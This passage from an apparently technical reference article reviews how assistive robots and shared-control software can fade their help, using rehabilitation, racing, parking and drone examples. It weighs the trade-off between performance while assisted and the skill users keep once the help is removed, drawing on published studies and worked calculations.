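Twenty trials without help would leave only about 1%. But the unassisted user's first push sends the machine 100% too far, while the largest miss during the fade is 24%, on the eighth trial. The first push after the help ends overshoots by 5.5%. (These figures, like the others for the lever, were calculated for this reference.)

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so in this model the user would learn just as much if the help rose from 0 to 95%, but their first push would miss by 100%. Fading is better timed because it gives the most help when the user's mistake is largest. It has another advantage if the user forgets, since most of the learning is then recent.

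The assistant doesn't even need an up-to-date estimate. If it keeps e = 1 throughout, the assisted gain climbs steadily to 2 and the user's belief follows a little behind. The largest miss is 18%, and about 20% of the gap remains at the end. The stale estimate matters less over time because the correction that relies on it is being faded out.

The schedule can't adjust to a slow learner. A user with η = 0.05 misses by up to 47% during the same fade and still has 59% of the gap left when the assistance ends.

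### Assist-as-needed

Rehabilitation therapists try to give patients only as much help with a movement as they need. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, turned this principle into a rule for a robot that helps people walk. They wanted the robot to keep both the person's errors and its own force small, so they gave it a cost that added the squares of the two. Using a model of how people adapt from one step to the next, they worked out the force that minimised this cost. Leaving aside a term for the size of the impairment, the rule has the form

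next assistance = f × current assistance + h × error

The second term adds help when the person makes an error, and h sets how strongly the robot responds. The first term makes the help decay when there is no error. Engineers call f the *forgetting factor*, although a higher value makes the help decay more slowly. In the model of human learning, the retention factor A has the same role as f.

The help needs to decay because a robot that only reacted to errors would stop adding help once they were gone, but wouldn't take any away. People tend to reduce their effort when errors are small, which researchers call *slacking*. Each time the person eases off, a small error appears and the robot adds a little more help. This can continue until the robot is doing all the work.

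Suppose a force of 10 newtons pushes someone's leg off course. On each step, the person keeps 90% of their counterforce and adds 20% of the force still uncancelled. A robot also adds 20% of the uncancelled force but keeps a different share of its own force. The table shows where they settle, again calculated for this reference.

| Share of its force the robot keeps | Person supplies | Robot supplies | Left uncancelled |
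|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With no forgetting, the robot's assistance stops changing only when there is no error, and without error the person's effort decays to zero. This robot also produces the best movements.

The rule that Emken and colleagues derived prevents this takeover because it always makes the robot forget faster than the person:

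robot's f = person's f / (1 + c·K²)

Here c is the penalty on the robot's force and K is the stiffness of the leg. In earlier experiments, people kept on average 76% of their force from step to step, and K was 3 newtons per centimetre. With the penalty the researchers chose, c = 0.1, the robot keeps 40% of its force from step to step.

They tested the rule on ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill. A robot attached to the left lower leg pushed it upwards during each forward swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, so that people stepped too high. This push simulated an injury. Everyone first adapted to it without help, then walked normally for 100 steps to lose the adaptation, and then experienced the push again while the robot cancelled part of it.

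With help, people's first errors were much smaller (p < 0.001). The help then fell as they adapted, but it never reached zero. One reason was that the rule allows some force in exchange for a smaller error. Another was that step height varies naturally, and the robot responded to this variation as if the person needed help. Emken and colleagues therefore made the robot respond very little to errors within three standard deviations of each person's usual step height. The help then decayed to zero for all ten people, returning briefly when a step fell outside that range. The aftereffects, which show how much people had learned to counter the push themselves, did not differ significantly from those after unassisted practice.

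Four people also walked with a robot whose forgetting factor was 0.90, above the human average. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the aftereffects were significantly smaller. The test was small, but the rule had predicted this failure.

Emken and colleagues set the target step height and the range of acceptable errors from each person's unassisted walking, which can't be measured in a patient who can't yet walk. They acknowledge that people adapt more slowly with this kind of help, and suggest magnifying errors instead when large errors are neither dangerous nor discouraging.

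### Slacking after a stroke

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested the same idea on 11 people who still had trouble moving an arm at least six months after a stroke. Each person wore a robotic frame on the weaker arm and followed a moving target on a screen.

The robot built up a map of how much force the person lacked at each place their hand could reach. The map stored forces in three directions at each of 120 points. Errors raised the forces near the hand's current position, and the forgetting term lowered them there when errors were small. To set the rate of forgetting, the researchers asked volunteers to let their arm go limp, raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target, and used the highest rate at which it still could.

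When people moved their arm from side to side without the forgetting term, the robot came to carry nearly the arm's whole weight, whether their impairment was mild or severe. With the forgetting term, the robot's help settled at a higher level for people with more severe impairments. The hand strayed further from the target, but still by less than 2 cm on average.

In another condition, people let the arm hang limp for the first five movements and then joined in. The robot with the forgetting term reduced its support once they joined in, most of all for those with the mildest impairments. Without that term, its support stayed high. So people can slack even when they can lift the arm and have been told to take part.

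Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether the extra effort helped anyone recover. Their design would allow such a test, because two groups could make the same movements with different rates of forgetting and therefore different amounts of effort.

### A need-based fade on the lever

Silent compensation gives a user less opportunity to slack. If the lever's user pushes half as hard, the corrected machine travels half as far, so the assistant isn't doing their work for them. But their belief about the machine can still slip back, and if the help only ever increased, they would have no errors to learn from, so a forgetting term is useful here too.

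Suppose that the assistant starts with full correction and then sets

next α = 0.8 × current α + 0.5 × miss

where the miss is a fraction of the target distance. The table compares this rule with the 20-trial schedule and with no help.

| Fade | Learning rate, η | Largest miss | Gap left after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.2 | 100% | 1% |
| Schedule | 0.2 | 24% | 10% |
| Need | 0.2 | 24% | 16% |
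| No help | 0.05 | 100% | 36% |
| Schedule | 0.05 | 47% | 59% |
| Need | 0.05 | 27% | 73% |

For the slow learner, the need-based rule keeps misses much smaller than the schedule does. But the user learns less in 20 trials, and on the 20th the rule is still correcting 61% of the mistake. Under the schedule, this user learns faster because they make larger errors. Which method is better depends on how serious a miss is.

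Natural variation causes the same difficulty here as it did for the walking robot. If a user has learned the true gain but misses by an average of 4% through ordinary slips, the correction settles at about 10%. The assistant would have to ignore small misses to switch itself off.

### A racing coach that fades

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, taught 48 people to steer a simulated race car, fading the assistance according to both a schedule and the driver's performance. The computer controlled the speed, and a motor in the steering wheel provided assistance on a scale from 100 to 0. At 100, the motor cancelled the driver's force and steered by itself. At 0, the driver felt only the natural pull of the tyres.

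Each lap earned a racing score out of 100, based on how much of the lap the driver finished, how fast they drove and how far they strayed off the track. The pass mark was 90. The software first calculated a change in assistance:

change = 1.5 × (90 − score) if the score is 90 or more

change = 0.8 × (90 − score) if the score is below 90

The software limited any fall in assistance to 15 points and any rise to 25. For example, a score of 96 would lower assistance by 9, and a score of 70 would raise it by 16. The software then blended the result with a planned S-curve, which falls slowly at first, fastest around lap 12 and slowly again at the end. Finally, it kept the level between S-shaped upper and lower bounds. After lap 12, the next level had to be between 35 and 71, whatever the driver had scored. After lap 23, it was always zero.

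The lower bound stopped the help from dropping sharply when someone scored well while getting a lot of it. The upper bound made sure that everyone eventually drove with little help, even those who were still struggling, so a driver's score mainly affected how soon they lost the help.

Everyone drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps, then, after a ten-minute break, eight more without help. Sixteen people trained with the fading assistance, 16 with none and 16 with the level fixed at 100. The table gives their average scores.

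| Training | Before, without help | After, without help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 |
| Full help | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

The fading group's final score was significantly higher than either other group's, and its drivers finished every test lap. They had started somewhat ahead, though not significantly, so gains are a fairer comparison than final scores. The fading group still gained about 50% more than the other groups.

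The comparison with drivers who trained without help is especially useful because, unlike the full-help group, they faced no sudden change at the test. They still did worse than the fading group. This agrees with the guidance hypothesis, because the fading group no longer had help by the end of training.

Full help surprisingly did about as well as practice alone, even though the drivers who received it had almost no control over the car during training. They could still feel how the wheel moved and see the line the car took, and they had also driven eight laps by themselves.

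The experiment can't show how much the score-based adjustments helped, because it had no group whose assistance followed the planned curve regardless of their scores. The fading group also saw which stage of assistance came next and got advice about it, such as to intervene carefully while the assistance was high. The test came ten minutes after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasted until the next day.

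### Blocking wrong moves

*Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot with no assistance level to turn down. Users moved their left arm from side to side to push a simulated cart, trying to swing up an attached pendulum and balance it upright. At each moment the robot either let the user's push through or cancelled it with an equal and opposite force. It never supplied the right push, so users could still fail.

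This help fades without a schedule because the robot rejects fewer pushes as the user improves. In the second study, the share of rejected pushes was closely related to how badly the user did on that attempt (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 in magnitude) and more weakly related to their skill at the start.

The two studies used different tests for rejecting a push. In the first, the robot rejected a push if it would make the next stretch of the task go worse even with an ideal controller taking over immediately afterwards. This is a lenient test because a good controller can recover from many poor pushes. Twenty-eight people made 30 attempts alone, 30 more with or without the robot's help, and a final 30 alone. Those who had trained with help improved significantly more on three of four measures, including how soon they got the pendulum upright (p = 0.0135), but not on how long they balanced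 it.

The second study was stricter and allowed a push only if it agreed in direction with an ideal controller's. With help, people succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 35% without it. Of the 53 people who took part, 20 trained with help and came back about a week later to work alone, while 13 worked alone both times. (The other 20 had the help in the second week.)

A week later, the trained group did not balance the pendulum significantly longer or get it upright significantly sooner than those who had practised alone. But their average error was lower (0.621 against 0.629, p = 0.0499), and their movements kept the pendulum closer to upright by another measure (p = 0.0002). Fitzsimons and colleagues conclude that people learned more with help and retained what they learned.

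That conclusion is too strong, because these tests treated 990 attempts by 33 people as independent, although attempts by the same person tend to be alike. When the researchers accounted for who had made each attempt, training had no significant overall effect on any of the four measures. On one measure, the trained group seemed to start the second session better before the others caught up (p = 0.045). This early advantage may be real, but it was small and brief.

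Still, the trained group went straight from the robot's help to none and showed no clear sign of being worse off. The blocking may have been less harmful than other constant guidance because users could feel when a push was wrong and had to find the right one themselves.

### How fades go wrong

An assistant that fades its help too early exposes the user to larger errors, but if it fades too late, the user learns less. Suppose the lever's assistant removes its help in equal steps over the first five trials, then leaves the user to practise alone for 15. The largest miss is 51%, and only 2% of the gap is left at the end. If it instead corrects fully for 15 trials and fades over the last five, the largest miss is still 51%, but 52% of the gap is left, and the next push without help overshoots by 35%.

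Late fading can make users dependent in another way, if they learn to leave part of the task to the machine. Shen and colleagues think drivers who lost full assistance all at once became confused and hesitant, which made them turn late and run off the track.

Performance-based fades also have to account for the assistance inflating users' scores. The full-help drivers scored about 95 by the end of training but 63 when they drove alone. On the lever, a user who still believes the gain is 1 misses by only 10% when the assistant corrects 90% of the mistake. If the assistant stopped helping after a few such misses, the user's next push would go 100% too far.

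With the lever, the assistant can undo the inflation by dividing the miss by 1 − α. A 10% miss with 90% correction then counts as a 100% miss. But a user who knows the true gain and accidentally pushes 3% too hard would appear to be 30% out. With full correction, 1 − α is zero, so this method doesn't work. A few attempts without help would give a more direct answer, provided that the user can fail safely.

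Fading the assistance also changes the system that the user is trying to learn. If the lever's assistant keeps e = 1, a push of 3 moves the machine 3.15 at the start of the 20-trial fade, 4.5 halfway through and 6 at the end. The user has to keep revising a belief that was right a few trials ago, much as people in the forearm experiment had to keep up with a fast decoder. In the racing study, drivers' scores became more uneven after about the tenth lap, as the help fell into its middle range, then converged again.

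Smaller steps make each change easier to follow but prolong the transition. An assistant can also reduce help only when it judges that the user is ready to learn, as the next section explains. Either way, it can tell the user when the help changes, as the racing coach did between laps. Then a user who sees the machine travel further than before knows the assistance has changed and doesn't have to wonder whether they pushed too hard.

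## How should an assistant weigh help now against skill later?

An assistant that fades its help, or lets a user make mistakes, gives up some performance now so that the user will do better alone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the reward the user earns while assisted and the reward they earn later without help. A designer who wants a single number to maximise can add the two:

total value = reward while assisted + β × later reward without help

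The weight β sets how much the unassisted reward counts, and it can decide the policy by itself. Take the four lever users who practised for 20 trials with different shares of their mistake corrected, then made one push alone. Suppose a designer adds up each user's practice misses, plus β times the miss on the unassisted push, and wants the smallest total. Full correction is best if β is below about 2.9, 90% correction from there to 4.1, half correction up to about 6.5, and no help above that. (These figures, and the others in this section that come from no named study, were calculated for this reference.)

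Most shared-control methods consider only performance with the help on, which amounts to setting β to zero.

### Letting cheap mistakes through

Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, argued that assistants should often support learning as well as performance, and proposed an algorithm called Stochastic Q Bumpers. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe how it works. The assistant calculates what the learner's chosen action would cost compared with an expert's:

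cost of the mistake = Q(s, a_expert) − Q(s, a_learner)

As before, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s, but here it is based on what really happens rather than what the user believes will happen. If the cost is above a threshold, the assistant may replace the learner's action with the expert's, with a probability proportional to the cost.

Suppose an assistant lets through any mistake that costs less than 0.5 and blocks each of the others with a probability equal to a tenth of its cost. A drone pilot's mistake that costs 0.4 always goes through, while one that costs 2 is blocked 20% of the time and one that costs 9 is blocked 90% of the time. The pilot sees the results of most small mistakes and avoids most of the serious ones. If the assistant always blocked mistakes above a certain cost, the pilot would never see their results and might go on making them.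 The drawback of blocking at random is that one in ten of the mistakes that cost 9 still happens.

Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several domains, including a complex flight control task. But Srivastava and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on parking drills that the evaluation relied on simulated users. The method also needs nearly optimal Q-values, which are hard to get for many real tasks, and it assumes that learners use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a score, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. After each attempt, it moves that action's score towards the reward it received plus the best score available in the next state.

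People may learn quite differently from a simple Q-learner. When a Q-learner learns the value of a push of 3 for a target at 3, it learns nothing about a target at 5. The lever's user instead revises a belief about the gain, which changes their push for every target at once.

### Finding where a user can learn

A mistake's cost doesn't show whether the user is ready to learn from it. *Proximal State Nudging* tries to estimate this using the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The method gives each state a *learnability*, based on the gap

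expected reward from here with help − expected reward from here without help

Suppose a driver scores 90 with help and 85 without it on a gentle bend, 80 and 40 on a hairpin, and 10 either way on a patch of ice. The gaps are 5, 40 and 0. The bend is too easy to teach the driver much and the ice is too hard, so the hairpin is the best place to practise. The software estimates the gap by training one model on assisted episodes and another on unassisted ones. It then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

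The assistant uses learnability in two ways. First, it looks a few steps ahead along several possible paths and gives each one a score:

score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × task reward

It takes the first action of the best path, then plans again. This steers the user towards states where they can learn, as long as task performance doesn't drop too much.

Second, it reduces its help in those states:

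α′ = α × (1 − learnability)

Here α is the expert program's normal share of control, whereas for the lever it was the share of the mistake that the assistant corrected. If α is 0.8, the expert program keeps 60% of the control where learnability is 0.25, but only 20% where it is 0.75. Srivastava and colleagues reduce the help because people can connect an outcome to their own actions only when assistance is low. With more help, someone may credit their own wrong input for a success that the assistant produced.

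The method doesn't need a model of how people learn, unlike the planner that Tian and colleagues built. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, avoided such a model in a similar way. Its software tracked how assistance changed a student's behaviour and used this to choose what to coach.

However, the gap measures how much the help improves the result, not how much the user could learn. Someone whose hands can't make fine joystick movements may do far better with help in nearly every state, however long they practise. The formula would score those states as highly learnable, and an assistant using it would take away help that the person will always need.

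The formula also goes wrong if the help does harm. Suppose an assistant corrects a skilled user from a stale estimate, and the user does worse with the help than without it. The gap is then negative, so learnability is close to zero, α′ stays close to its maximum, and the user keeps getting nearly full help that makes their results worse. A designer who combined this method with belief correction would need to check separately that the correction still improves the result.

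### Simulated landers

Srivastava and colleagues first compared five kinds of practice in Lunar Lander, using simulated students that learned by a neural-network version of Q-learning. One group practised without help. The other four had nudging, ordinary blended control (a weighted mix of the user's and machine's commands), Stochastic Q Bumpers, or an algorithm labelled "Reddy et al., 2018".

The last label is easy to misread because the same three researchers published two assistants for Lunar Lander that year. The comparison used the one from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring, given its sensor readings and the pilot's command. It discards the actions whose value falls below a threshold and executes whichever of the rest is closest to what the pilot did, without inferring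 what the pilot believes. The belief-correcting assistant from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* instead chooses the action that should produce the outcome the pilot expected. That assistant was not in the comparison, so the results don't show how silent compensation for a mistaken belief would have ranked.

After 300 episodes, the students who had practised with nudging earned significantly more reward without help than any other group, and landed more often. While assisted, they did about as well as the students with Stochastic Q Bumpers or the Reddy algorithm. The students who practised alone crashed many times.

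Students who practiced with help did better on an unassisted test than students who practiced without it. This result describes an early stage of learning, because 300 episodes was only long enough for the students without help to start landing, and they might have caught up later. The help was also very light, with α at 0.1. Higher values didn't improve assisted performance and left the students worse on their own.

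### Racing and parking

Srivastava and colleagues then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two experiments in the CARLA driving simulator, one on racing and one on parking, with 30 people in each. In each experiment, ten practised with nudging, ten with blended control at α = 0.8, and ten alone.

The racers drove a simulated two-mile track as fast as they could. They did two laps without help, two practice laps, and two more without help. In the parking task, people had to park in a 13-metre gap between two cars. They made two attempts without help, four practice attempts, two more without help, and two from a starting angle they hadn't seen before. "Gain" in the table means the improvement from the first unassisted attempts to the last.

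| Result for the nudging group | Compared with blended control | Compared with practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gains in smoothness and in closeness to an expert's path | Larger, but not reported as significant | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions in practice | Low in both groups | Fewer than half as many |
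| Parking: gains from the familiar angle | Larger, with weak evidence | Larger, with weak evidence |
| Parking: gains from the new angle | More than 7 times as large at best | Larger |
| Parking: collisions in practice | More | Fewer than 60% as many |

The abstract cites the best of these results, which are up to seven times the gain of blended control (parking at the new angle) and 50% fewer collisions than practice alone (racing). The sevenfold ratio can also mean that the blended group hardly improved.

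Whether nudging was the best choice depends on what the driver wants. A racer who cares only about lap time, and doesn't mind crashing in a simulator, should have practised alone. Someone who cares only about avoiding collisions while learning to park should have used blended control. Nudging did well for someone who wants a reasonable amount of both, as its designers intended.

These estimates are rough because each group had ten people. The researchers report standard errors and use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. The unassisted test came at the end of the same session, after two or four practice attempts, and no participants returned on a later day. Srivastava and colleagues list longer studies of retention as a next step.

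The experiments also can't show which part of the method worked. If the software applied the α′ rule as written, the nudging group had less help on average than the blended group, and perhaps anyone who lost less than 80% of the control would have learned more. A fourth group with a lower but constant share of help would have tested this. In the parking task, the planner treated the task reward as a constant, so it guided people to the starting point with the highest learnability and had no trade-off to make.

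Because the researchers expected people to learn slowly, they estimated this learnability beforehand from other novices (17 for parking) rather than from the person driving, and assumed it would stay fixed for the hour. This is another form of the stationarity assumption. In the Lunar Lander simulation, however, the software updated its estimates every 30 episodes as the students improved.

People who practised parking alone mainly said they had learned how sensitive the steering wheel was, while those who were nudged more often described new parking strategies. These are only self-reports, but they suggest that practising alone taught people more about the car's dynamics and that nudging taught them more about how to park.

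### When does teaching pay for itself?

No published experiment appears to have compared silent compensation, teaching and fading on the same task. The driving studies did not correct users' beliefs, and the racing coach that faded its help did not teach dynamics directly. Until someone runs that comparison, a designer has to estimate the drawbacks of each approach.

Suppose that teaching a user the true dynamics causes 12 extra failures during the lessons, and lowers their chance of failing without help from 80% to 20%. Afterwards the assistant goes back to correcting their commands, and the user never fails while it works, but it is missing in 5% of trials. In each of those trials, the lessons save an average of 0.6 failures. Over all trials they save 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 per trial, so they pay for themselves after

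12 / 0.03 = 400 trials

Teaching becomes worthwhile after 2,000 trials if the help is missing in only 1% of them, and after 100 trials if it is missing in 20%.

Another option is an assistant that fades its help over a short training period, then restores it for everyday use. Suppose this causes 4 extra failures and leaves the user failing 40% of the time without help. The table shows the total failures under each policy when help is missing in 5% of trials.

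| Trials after training | Trials without help | Silence | Fading | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 400 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 44 | 32 |

Silence is best for up to 200 trials, fading for 200 to 800, and teaching for more than 800. At 400 trials, teaching and silence do about equally well, and fading does better than both. But fading's advantage depends on restoring the help afterward. If the help stayed off, this user would fail 160 times in the next 400 trials.

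The calculation leaves out forgetting, which can reverse the result. Suppose the benefit of the lessons halves every 200 trials because the user rarely practises alone. The lessons will then prevent fewer than nine failures, however long the user keeps the machine, which is less than the 12 they cause. If the benefit halves every 400 trials, the lessons will have prevented as many failures as they caused after about 680 trials.

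It also assumes that the silently assisted user keeps failing 80% of the time. Real users would learn something from those failures, as the lever's user does when the assistant breaks down, so teaching would take more than 400 trials to become the better choice.

But some failures are worse than others. A user can take lessons in a simulator or in open airspace, but can't choose where the assistant will break down. If an unplanned failure is ten times as bad as one in a lesson, teaching becomes worthwhile after 40 trials. For a drone that flies near people, this ratio probably matters more than any of the other numbers.

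The 5% may not stay fixed either. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a model in which people gain skill through practice, lose it when they delegate, and delegate more when doing so improves their short-run results. In this model, help can raise performance at first but later leave it lower than it would have been without AI. This is a theorem about a model and isn't based on measurements of real users. Still, someone who could once manage without help on a fifth of their trials may later be unwilling to try.

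### Who sets the weights?

In both driving experiments, the researchers set w₁ and w₂ to 0.5. Equal weights don't give learnability and task reward equal importance unless a designer puts them on a common scale. Learnability lies between 0 and 1, whereas a good Lunar Lander game earns more than 200 points.

There is also no reason for the weights to be the same everywhere. Schmucker (2025) describes an online tutoring system that used data from a million students to choose hints. Hints that were best for one outcome, such as getting the next attempt right, were not always best for another, such as finishing the session. The system therefore chose which outcome to aim for separately for each question, and this improved results in a trial of 166,000 practice sessions. A flying assistant could similarly favour learning in an empty field and performance near a building. (The tutoring system's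 two main goals were success on the second attempt and performance over the whole session, so it did not have to weigh either against skill months later.)

The people affected may weigh help now against skill later differently. A company that hires drone pilots for a season has little reason to help them build skills they will use elsewhere, while the pilots may care about those skills a lot. Someone standing under the drone cares about failures now. It seems reasonable for a regulator or employer to limit the risk, and for the user to choose how much to learn within that limit. A maker who fixes the weights in advance makes this choice for everyone, probably without consulting them.

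### Should users see and control the help?

Srivastava and colleagues mention the danger that operators may not be able to tell their own inputs from the machine's corrections. A light that shows when the assistant is active would partly address this, and a display comparing the user's command with the corrected one would help more. Users could then also notice when the correction had become outdated.

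Giving users control over the assistance is technically easy. In the trial-and-error assistant that Reddy and colleagues built, a single setting between 0 and 1 determines how poor an action has to be before the software replaces it, and the user can adjust this setting. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 people steered a cursor under five kinds of assistance, including one whose level they set by hand. But the experiment measured performance during the task, such as success rate and completion time, so it can't show whether people choose the level that is best for their skill.

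Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that people often take more help than is good for their skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked an AI for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoids that problem by assigning help at random. Across trials with 1,222 people, on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, AI help improved results while it was available. Once it was removed, people who had received it did worse and were more likely to give up than those who had not.

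A drone pilot facing a tricky landing will want the assistant's correction on, and will want it on for the next landing too. The temptation is similar for someone solving a puzzle with an AI that supplies answers, though the tasks are very different and that AI takes over more of the work than an assistant that rescales a command.

Software that overrules the user's choice creates a different problem. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes two tutoring policies that let students choose how to tackle each problem, then sometimes overrode the choice. One policy overruled 12 of 39 students on all ten problems, while the other never overruled 13 of 39. The first 12 students' choices had no effect, so it might have been more honest not to offer them.

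A compromise is to ask users about their aims and let the assistant handle the details. A pilot could say they want to be able to land alone by June, and the assistant could plan when to reduce its help. The pilot would keep a switch that restores full help at any moment, such as in a strong wind or on a bad day.

### Users who don't adapt

Some users won't change how they act, and an assistant that insists on teaching them wastes their time. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that estimates a user's *adaptability*, the probability that a user who sees the robot heading for a different goal will switch to that goal.

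The robot arm had to clear two bottles from a table while a user steered it with a joystick. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle first and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step on which it seemed to be disagreeing with the user. Four steps of disagreement therefore lost it more than the one extra point it gained from the better bottle. The robot started towards the better bottle, but if the user kept pushing the other way, it lowered its estimate of their adaptability and followed their direction.

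In a study of 51 people, the researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the better choice. With the adaptive robot, nine of 16 people had switched to the better bottle by the third and final trial. When the robot just followed the user, only two of 17 switched. A third version ignored the joystick and always went for the better bottle, so it got the best results, but people trusted it significantly less than the adaptive robot (p = 0.010). Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed the user, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

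The users had little reason to insist, since the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and nothing depended on which went first. People who care about a goal would probably switch less often. The study also didn't check whether those who switched would choose the better bottle without the robot, so it measured how far people went along with the robot, not what they learned.

The same idea could still reduce the number of failures that teaching causes. Suppose that only half of users learn anything from the 12-failure lessons in the earlier example. If the assistant teaches everyone, the lessons take 800 trials on average to make up for the failures they cause. If it can recognise the users who aren't learning after three failures and return to silent correction for them, the lessons cause an average of 7.5 failures per user and make up for them after 500 trials.

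Users who are unwilling to change are hard to recognise. Someone who keeps overshooting after three failures may be unwilling, but they may also learn slowly or not have noticed that anything is wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that a user's adaptability stays fixed throughout the task, so their robot might give up on someone who was about to change. Little is lost if the task is a choice between bottles, because the user still gets the bottle they asked for. A mistaken belief about a lever is different, because nobody prefers to believe that its gain is 1 when it is 2. Before an assistant gives up on teaching a user with such a belief, it should tell them what it has noticed and ask whether they want to go on.
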